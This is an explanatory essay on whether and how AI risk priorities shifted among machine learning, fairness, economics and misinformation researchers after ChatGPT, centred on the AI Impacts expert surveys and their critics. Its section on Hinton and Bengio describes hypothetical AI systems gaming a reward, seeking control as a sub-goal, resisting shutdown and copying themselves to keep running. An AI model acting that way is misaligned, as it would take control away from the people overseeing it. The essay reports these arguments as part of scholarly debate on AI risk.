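# How AI risk priorities changed within research fields after the release of ChatGPT

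## What a change in priorities means, and where the fields stood before ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, it had brought generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code, to a mass public. Researchers had already been studying the dangers of AI for years, mostly in separate fields. In machine learning, the discipline that builds AI systems, a minority of researchers worked on keeping them safe. Scholars of algorithmic fairness studied discrimination by automated decisions. Economists studied how automation affects jobs and wages, and misinformation researchers studied how false claims spread and whom they persuade. Each field had its own view of which AI risks came first. A common claim is that ChatGPT changed these priorities, for example by leading machine learning researchers to rank extinction first or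 making economists steadily more worried about unemployment.

Such claims are hard to check, because almost no field ranked the same list of AI risks both before and after November 2022. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their answers after seeing the others'. The results are unusually detailed, but there are no equivalent results from before ChatGPT. They note that few earlier surveys had compared AI risks with one another; most had asked about the danger from AI as a whole. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added questions on a broad range of risks to the AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers only in 2023, seven years into the series. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*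 (2026), an annual survey for the insurer AXA, experts ranked AI and big data first among the world's emerging risks, up from fourth in 2025. But those experts were comparing AI with climate change and geopolitical instability, so the ranking doesn't show whether, for instance, concern about bias has fallen relative to concern about cyberattacks.

Two of the risks that recur on such lists need defining. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This definition is close to the one in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss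 of Control* (2025), it covers any case where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not they could regain control. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Loss of control could lead to that outcome but need not, and there are other routes to it, such as a person using AI to make a pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity, and only some experts find the worst ones credible. A poll about one of these risks is therefore a poor substitute for a poll about the other.

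### Four meanings of priority

An AI risk's priority is where a field ranks it relative to other AI risks. Researchers have used at least four measures of priority: how probable the harm is, how severe it would be, how much attention the risk gets in published papers or in the worries people name, and how much effort it deserves.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of probability and severity, as risk managers usually do. Risks with the same combined score can still differ in their chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Three risks tied at an average severity of 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, weapons and cyberattacks, and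 competition between developers. Yet the experts gave the first two about a 21% chance of catastrophe and competition about 17%, though the margins of error overlap. The gap was larger when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions. Competition then fell to 7%, while weapons, dangerous capabilities and environmental harm were all at 12%. Experts who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still rank the risks differently if they disagree about how well regulation will work.

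The risks that most concern experts are not always the ones they rate most severe. When the same panel picked the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24, though it had ranked twentieth by severity. This may be partly because the experts scored severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list. It may also be partly because a harm people see every week stays on their minds even when they expect it to be mild. The word "concern" is also ambiguous. Grace and colleagues, who asked how much concern various scenarios deserve, point out that a respondent might mean the scenario is likely, disastrous, or both, and that they cannot tell these apart from their data.

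The amount of work on a topic also doesn't show how much work people think it should get. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people connected with the main conference on algorithmic fairness. Respondents rated the development of fair algorithms moderately high for intellectual merit but ranked it behind three other topics as a priority for future work. How much work a topic should get also depends on whether more work would help. A researcher may consider a risk grave and still not want more money spent on it, because nobody has a promising method or because plenty of people are already working on it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, and they warn that their ranking reflects only perceived danger.

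These measures can move in opposite directions within a single survey series, so one measure alone can mislead readers about whether a field became more worried. Grace and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the average probability that machine learning researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose slightly.

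### Three kinds of evidence and their usual errors

The best evidence of change comes from surveys that repeat the same question. Most repeated surveys of researchers are repeated cross-sections, in which the organisers question a new sample from the same population each time. The usual problem is that the wording or the sample changes between surveys. Wording matters greatly when the subject is a remote catastrophe. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the size of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples. A shift of a few percentage points between two surveys is therefore meaningful only if the wording stayed the same. The AI Impacts surveys also changed their sample, going from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023, although the organisers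 checked and found that researchers from the original two answered much like the rest. The Clark Center polls of economists come closer to following the same people because they use a standing panel.

Counting papers avoids the problem of question wording that surveys have, but it is common to confuse the number of papers on a topic with their share of the total. Suppose a conference grows from 500 papers to 1,600, and its papers on discrimination grow from 50 to 80. The number of discrimination papers has risen by 60%, but their share has halved, from 10% to 5%. Because priorities are relative, the share is usually the better measure of them.

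Shares of papers can also be misread. Laufer and colleagues sorted the fairness conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and put 69% under fairness, 26% each under transparency and accountability, 17% under long-term impact, and 31% under other topics. These shares add up to 169% because one paper can fall under several headings, so one share can rise without another falling. The labels can mislead too. The most common subject under "long-term impact" was trust and disinformation, so the 17% is not a measure of early work on existential risk.

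The topics covered in an official review can also be a misleading guide to priorities. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition has none of these. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. The removal of the section on bias is therefore not evidence that anyone had come to think bias less important.

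Joint statements, such as the two widely publicised 2023 open letters on AI safety, are the easiest evidence to find but the hardest to generalise from, because the signers select themselves. A thousand signatures could come from a tenth of a field, with no record of whether the other nine tenths disagreed, never saw the letter, or disliked one sentence in it. A letter does show that particular people put their names to a claim on a particular date, which is useful when they are prominent or had earlier held the opposite view.

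Self-selection also affects surveys, but readers can usually see how many people did not respond. Laufer and colleagues wrote to 918 people and received 60 responses. Grace and colleagues received answers from 15% of the people they reached. Saeri and colleagues recruited some participants through a public form on which experts could nominate themselves, and they acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts.

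### When a field changes its mind and nobody in it does

Fields gain and lose members, and AI research has gained a great many. These changes in membership can shift a field's average view even if no one changes their mind, which is called a composition effect. Even a survey with perfect wording and response rates can therefore mislead readers about why an average moved.

The arithmetic is short. Let A be the field's old average. Let w be the share of today's members who were there before, S the average view of those stayers now, and E the average view of the entrants. Today's average is then w × S + (1 − w) × E, and taking away the old average gives

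change = w × (S − A) + (1 − w) × (E − A)

In a hypothetical field of 100 members, 20% rank loss of control among their top three risks. Another 100 people join, and 40% of them rank it that highly. Half of the current members were there before, so w is 0.5. If no one changes their mind, the first term is 0.5 × (20 − 20), or zero, and the second is 0.5 × (40 − 20), or 10 points, so the share for the whole field rises from 20% to 30%.

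Concern can also fall across a field while its original members grow more worried. If the share of original members who were worried rose from 20% to 30%, but an equal number of newcomers joined and only 5% of them were worried, the share for the whole field would drop from 20% to 17.5%.

The formula also does not isolate the effect of departures. Suppose that nobody joins the original 100, but 50 of the 80 unworried members leave for other work. Of the 50 who remain, 20 are worried, which is 40%. Now w is 1 and the whole rise of 20 points appears in the first term, which makes it look like a change of mind. To tell the two apart, researchers have to survey the same people twice and compare the stayers' answers with their earlier ones. Repeated cross-sections do not allow this comparison. A second-best check is to ask respondents how long they have been in the field and compare veterans with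 newcomers.

The effect may well be large in machine learning. In the autumn of 2023, the median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey had spent five years in their area of AI. So at least half had entered that area after the first survey in 2016, though some of them will have moved from another area of AI.

A change in a field's priorities is just as real when it comes from recruitment. If newcomers care more about loss of control, the field will publish more on it and review such papers more favorably. Priorities may have changed because arguments and evidence persuaded existing members, or because the field drew in people who already held the view. A claim that "researchers have become more worried" usually means the first.

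### November 2022 as a dividing line

The release of ChatGPT is an obvious but imperfect dividing line, because too much else happened soon afterwards. The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 were fourteen months apart. Among the events in between, Grace and colleagues list the launches of ChatGPT, its stronger successor GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the two open letters, and the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. If machine learning researchers changed their views over those months, surveys taken at either end cannot show which of these events was responsible.

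Other fields have rival explanations too. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had taken them from near zero to above 5% by the middle of 2023. This made hiring more expensive at technology firms, which is where economists first look for the effects of AI. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen since late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared but also when higher interest rates were starting to have an effect. For misinformation researchers, the confounding events were the 2024 elections in India, the European Union, Britain and the United States, which would have raised interest in political falsehoods with or without chatbots. After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments also began to fund AI safety institutes, and new funding can change what people work on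 even if their concerns stay the same.

November 2022 is also an imprecise dividing line. Image generators had reached the public that summer, and machine learning researchers had been using large language models since at least 2020, so the change was less sudden to them than to outsiders. Some of the largest jumps in attention came much later, after developers had turned to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), the risk of extinction from AI went mainstream in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic had said they took it seriously. AI also rose from fourth to first in the Ipsos ranking between 2025 and 2026. A study that stops in 2023 would miss both changes, and one that runs to 2026 would be wrong to credit ChatGPT with everything. It is best to use November 2022 as a reference date without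 assuming what caused any change.

### The four fields in late 2022

Before ChatGPT, most machine learning researchers were trying to make models more capable. Those who studied risk tended to work on faults they could measure in a laboratory, such as image classifiers that misread slightly altered pictures, or models that nobody could interpret. A smaller group worried about loss of control. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of their argument, that an advanced system will deliver exactly what its makers ask for, which may not be what they want. Researchers treated bias as related to AI safety more than central to it. The AI Impacts surveys gave respondents interpretability, formal verification, existential risk and policy as examples of "AI safety research", and Grace and colleagues did not try out a version that mentioned bias until 2023.

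Fairness scholars were most concerned with allocative harm, which occurs when a system unfairly withholds a good such as a job, a loan or medical care. Laufer and colleagues found that most of the field's papers on fairness dealt with gaps in outcomes between social groups, and that the most popular public datasets concerned income, credit and the risk scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. Some scholars, mainly those who studied bias in language and image models, focused on representational harm, which occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. The field had produced little work on regulation and how to enforce it, and some members complained about this. When asked which other values the field should take up, members suggested safety and the fight against misinformation, among many others.

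Economists thought of AI as the latest form of automation. In their standard account, machines took over particular tasks and lowered the demand for labour there, while higher productivity raised demand elsewhere and new kinds of task appeared. They disagreed about how these effects balanced, and worried mostly about workers whose skills a machine could copy and the gap between those workers' wages and everyone else's. Only a minority feared permanent mass unemployment, and existential risk rarely came up. Some economists had begun to score occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not by itself mean job loss.

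Before ChatGPT, misinformation researchers saw the central problem as people making and spreading false stories. The field had grown up around the American election of 2016 and then the pandemic, with its rumours about vaccines. The AI they studied was mainly the algorithms that social media platforms use to choose what users see. They worried that deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, and propaganda written by language models would become problems in the near future, and a few teams had already tested such propaganda in experiments. Researchers also disagreed, as they still do, about how much harm false content does. Some held that it reaches few people and changes few minds, and doubted that making more of it, by whatever means, would do much additional harm.

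## Machine learning researchers in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys

The main before-and-after evidence on machine learning researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey opened ten months after the release. Most of the questions stayed the same.

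### Who answered, and what they saw

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016. For the 2022 survey, the organisers wrote to a random half of the people who had published at either conference the year before, because another survey was using the other half. 738 people replied, a response rate of 17%.

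The 2023 survey was much larger. Grace and colleagues added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and wrote to every author they could find. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward, after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate.

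To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, the organisers put most questions to a random subset of respondents. They also randomised the wording. For example, half the respondents were asked for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half were asked for the probability that it would be feasible by each of several fixed years. If a change between waves appears under both wordings, the choice of wording probably didn't cause it.

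Questions about catastrophe also came in several versions. Everyone got the general version, which asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022, the surveys also included direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw at most one of these direct questions.

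### Human-level AI moved closer

Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The main results of the three waves were:

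| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
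| Share wanting society to prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023. Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that respondents asked to name years put the 50% point 29 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 46 years away. In 2023 the figures under both wordings were twelve years lower, at 17 and 34 years.

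The change between surveys is therefore more trustworthy than the date itself. In 2023, swapping one wording for the other moved the forecast by 17 years, more than the whole shift since 2022. The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour were 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should presumably be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that getting a single curve from the answers also requires judgement calls, both in fitting a probability distribution to each person's reply and in combining the distributions. Those choices matter less when comparing surveys, as long as the analysts make them the same way each time.

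Some forecasts changed by much less than a decade. Of 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving moved only two years earlier and was still later than in the 2016 survey. The largest change was in researchers' expectation that AI would go on to do everything else within a few decades.

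### The odds of catastrophe hardly moved

One might expect researchers who think human-level AI is closer to think catastrophe more likely. The general question does not require this, because it tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. Someone could move the date from 2060 to 2047 and leave the odds of a bad result exactly where they were. The results by wording, from Grace and colleagues, were:

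| Wording | Median, 2022 and 2023 | Mean, 2022 and 2023 | Share answering 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5%, 5% | 14%, 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5%, 5% | 15.7%, 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10%, 10% | 20.5%, 19.4% | 51% |
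| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | not asked, 5% | not asked, 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the general question in 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

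The only sizeable change is the fall in the mean on the general question, where the share answering 10% or more also dropped from 48% to 38%. The two direct questions about extinction show no such fall, so the results do not establish that researchers became less worried about it. They are weak evidence that concern was stable, though, because only 149 and 162 people answered the direct questions in 2022. Based on the published standard deviations, the change in each mean has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the surveys could have missed a modest rise or fall in concern.

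Of these questions about loss of control, only the one about human inability to control AI has a baseline from before ChatGPT, and it shows no clear change. In both years, respondents gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. In 2022 Grace suggested that this might be due to chance, since different people had answered each version and the median lay near the divide between 5% and 10%. That explanation is less convincing for 2023, when the samples were much larger and the gap between the means was more than two and a half times its standard error. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

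Answers to two other repeated questions were just as stable. One question was about the argument that AI doing its own research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, found that 29% of respondents thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. The figure was also 29% in 2023. The other question was how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 55% in 2023.

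### Support for safety research rose before ChatGPT

Almost all of the increase in support for safety research took place between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, before ChatGPT was released. The share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize it more rose by 19 points in that period and by two points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is within the margin of error. Researchers had also become less optimistic before ChatGPT's release, with the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome falling by half between 2016 and 2022.

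The question is an imperfect measure of priorities because respondents said how much society should prioritize safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and that baseline changes over time. If safety research grew between 2022 and 2023, a researcher with a fixed idea of the right amount should have become less likely to answer "more". A flat result could therefore hide some increase in how much safety research people wanted. Respondents also understood the term broadly, or at least did not object to a broad definition. Half of those who answered in 2023 saw work on bias listed as an example of safety research, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other half.

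The surveys come closer to measuring relative priority with a set of questions about Stuart Russell's argument that AI may follow requests too literally. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 30% thought it less valuable and 39% saw no difference. Many researchers evidently accept that the problem is serious but don't want their field to put it first. Grace and colleagues report that the 2022 answers followed the same pattern, and that respondents by then already rated the problem as more important and urgent than respondents had in 2016.

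AI Impacts has also published the 2024 wave, with 1,580 respondents, and describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The last phrase suggests that expected dates moved earlier again, but the headline doesn't show by how much, or whether the median probability of catastrophe changed this time. The organisation calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is puzzling because its own 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents.

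### False information ranked first in 2023

In the 2023 survey, 1,345 machine learning researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, tied at 73%, and worsening economic inequality was at 71%. These ratings do not fit the claim that machine learning researchers came to rank extinction first.

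Two of the eleven scenarios describe a loss of control. In one, a powerful AI system has its goals set wrongly and causes a catastrophe. In the other, systems pursuing the wrong goals gain great power, and people have less say in decisions. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by the share of respondents who answered "extreme", and these two came seventh and tenth, behind bias that makes unjust situations worse, which came sixth. More than half of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for six scenarios. The five with the highest percentages were all about other risks, so at most one of the loss-of-control scenarios reached a majority. Every scenario received one of these two ratings from more than 30% of respondents.

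These answers are compatible with a median of 10% for extinction through loss of control. A researcher can give that outcome a 10% chance and still find false information more concerning, because false information is already here. The answers also cover only a thirty-year window, and someone who expects human-level AI in 2080 has little reason to worry about losing control of it by 2053.

AI Impacts did not ask for these ratings in 2016 or 2022, so the 2023 ranking cannot show that false information rose to the top after ChatGPT, or that loss of control had ranked lower before. Researchers may have been reacting partly to the same news as the public in 2023, or they may have held the same view for years. Grace and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from that year in which 85% of the American public were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, more than about anything else on the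 list.

### Whether the 2022 and 2023 samples match

The biggest change between the two waves was the addition of new venues. Grace and colleagues could test its effect because 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original conferences. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence differed by only about three months between this group and participants who had published only at the new venues, so the new venues cannot account for the 13-year shift in that date. For full automation of labour, the two groups differed by about six years, which is still small compared with the 48-year shift. The published table covers only the dates of milestones. On the odds of extinction, the organisers give only a general statement that the two groups had similar opinions.

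Drop-out is a less familiar problem and may be a more serious one. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. As a result, 97% answered the general question about outcomes in 2023, compared with 76% in 2022. If the people who left early in 2022 were less worried than the rest, the 2022 average was too high. In the extreme case where all of them would have answered zero, the 2022 mean would have been about 10.6% instead of 14%, and roughly two thirds of the apparent fall would disappear. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is another reason to treat the fall with caution.

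A change in the mix of respondents could also have shifted the averages, and the 2023 results allow a rough check. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. Grace and colleagues consider the effect of seniority small. An influx of newer researchers should, if anything, have raised concern, so it does not explain why the median did not change.

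### The people who did not answer

Most criticism of the surveys concerns the 85% of invited researchers who did not respond in 2023. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) made the usual argument that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. The surveys could also be biased in another direction. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might expect advanced AI sooner, whatever they think of its dangers.

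Grace answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey sent to about 20,000 people; an analysis of 199 surveys would predict about 10%. Most recipients could not have known that there would be questions about extinction. Only 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample cannot have consisted mainly of people already committed to worrying about AI. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

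The last of these replies is the best, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote their views on it. However, it defends the median better than the mean. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9%, so having too many of them would raise the mean and the share answering 10% or more.

The median is also less secure than Grace suggests. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but the median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if only 48% of non-respondents would have done the same. Nobody has shown that the two groups differ by ten points, but a difference of that size would not require a large influx of activists among the respondents.

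Grace and colleagues compared public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women and people working in industry were roughly two thirds as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to answer, and since people who had studied there gave higher odds of extinction, this would make the survey's estimates slightly too low. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". So some people do refuse because of their opinions, but twelve answers are too few to estimate how many.

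Non-response is less of a problem for the comparison between 2022 and 2023. The response rates were close, and a bias that stayed the same in both surveys would distort the estimated level of concern much more than the estimated change.

### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Another objection is that the questions produce the alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invites speculation about extinction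 without specifying how it would happen, and so draws attention away from more urgent harms.

Dietterich is right that the general question contains that assumption. The direct questions about extinction do not, yet in 2023 they produced medians of 5% or 10% and higher means than the general question, so the assumption does not seem to be what raises the numbers. Van Erven's point about mechanisms is fair, since even the wording about loss of control leaves respondents to imagine the details. But that wording is the more specific of the two that AI Impacts used in both years, and it drew the higher answers, so more detail might not have lowered them.

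Mentioning extinction could still plant the idea. Grace notes that half of the respondents saw the scenarios about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction. She also defends asking the question, arguing that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the public would have had good reason to feel reassured if this had been true. This justifies running the survey, but Grace accepts that it doesn't make the answers good forecasts, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully.

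Some critics suspect that respondents who wrote 5% meant something far smaller, such as one in a million, because few people are used to thinking about remote probabilities. Grace replies that someone with such a small number in mind would round it to 0% or 1%. She more readily concedes that it is unclear which outcomes the answers refer to. The direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the survey showed.

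AI Impacts' funding has also raised suspicion, because some of it has come from Open Philanthropy and other organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. Grace says that AI Impacts has little reason to please any one funder because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. AI Impacts has published its data and full list of questions, so sceptics can at least check the analysis.

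Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that even after its expansion, the survey left out AI ethics conferences, including FAccT, the main venue for research on algorithmic fairness. The results describe people who publish at machine learning venues. Fairness researchers, who are mostly a different group, might well have ranked bias higher than sixth.

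A team at University College London departed more radically from the AI Impacts approach. The team observed that most earlier surveys had asked AI researchers for predictions, and it instead asked whether the extreme promises and threats in public debate reflected researchers' own attitudes. Grace has compared the two methods, mostly unfavourably to the London survey. It was 53% larger, but its response rate was 4%, it appears to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and Grace found no report of attempts to measure non-response bias. She is hardly a neutral judge, but a 4% response rate leaves much more room for self-selection than the AI Impacts survey's 15%. The difference in response rates does not settle whether surveys should ask researchers for predictions, and a forecast of extinction is a poor guide to what researchers would like their field to work on.

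## Machine learning researchers and loss of control, 2023 to 2026

The AI Impacts surveys show no clear rise in machine learning researchers' concern about extinction up to October 2023, when the median estimate for extinction through loss of control was still 10%. People who say that concern has risen usually point to other evidence, such as famous scientists who changed their minds, widely signed public statements, and newer surveys that asked different questions. None of this evidence includes a question that was also asked before ChatGPT's release, so it is better at showing who worries, and why, than how much the average researcher's views have changed.

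### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. In the spring of 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn publicly that people could lose control of AI, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody knows how to tell an AI system exactly what they want. The computer scientist Scott Niekum gave an example to Michigan Public (2023): a robot that earns a reward for every inch it gets off the ground may fetch a ladder instead of learning to jump.
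2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources and influence. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Hinton explained it through sub-goals: a system that can set its own will find that more control helps with nearly everything.
3. A system more capable than its supervisors could then resist correction. In the scenario that Oman Observer describes, companies and governments give powerful systems work in business or war, and the systems resist attempts to shut them down or copy themselves to keep running.
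4. Such systems may arrive soon.
5. Since nobody can rule this out, preparation should start now. Bengio said that existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but added: "But in one, two, five years? There is too much uncertainty."

The first three steps are older than ChatGPT, and Stuart Russell had argued the first for years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the fourth. Hinton said he had once expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer did. GPT-4 seemed to him to contain far more knowledge than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Copies of a digital model can also learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which brains cannot do. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but by mid-2023 he was suggesting five to 20 years.

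These two changes of mind were therefore largely about timing. In 2023 the wider field also moved its forecast dates earlier, without raising its estimated odds of catastrophe. The two reactions are compatible, because a researcher who has always put the chance of disaster at 10% has much more reason to work on it, and to say so publicly, if it could happen within ten years rather than fifty.

### Yann LeCun's reply

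LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejected the argument on several grounds. He denied that human-level AI was close. Language models learn to predict text, and in his view they have no proper model of the physical world and cannot plan, so human-level AI would need new designs. He said that worrying about its safety in 2023 was like worrying in 1930 about how to make turbojets safe. He also held that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that humans have this wish because they evolved as social animals. He expected engineers to develop advanced systems gradually, build guardrails into the systems' objectives, and correct faults as they appeared. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) places LeCun at one end of the range of estimates, with the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman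 Yampolskiy at the other, with 99%.

The point about domination does not answer the second step of the argument, because a system could seek control as a means to some mundane goal without wanting power for its own sake. The point about guardrails holds only if engineers can specify them reliably, which contradicts the first step.

LeCun's reply about timing was stronger, and much of the field agreed with it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people in all areas. That reply is much weaker now. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that AI has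 become good enough at programming, mathematics, research and working coherently for long periods to make recursive self-improvement plausible, meaning that an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. LeCun may still be right that human-level AI needs new designs, but AI systems might now help to find them.

### Four statements and what they asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people had signed it by the end of May, according to Michigan Public (2023). Future of Life Institute (2026) lists Bengio and Elon Musk among them. The letter included questions about whether to risk propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people and, last, loss of control.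 Someone worried mainly about jobs could therefore have signed it.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement did not propose a policy or explain how extinction might happen, so it is evidence of concern about existential risk in general, not specifically about loss of control.

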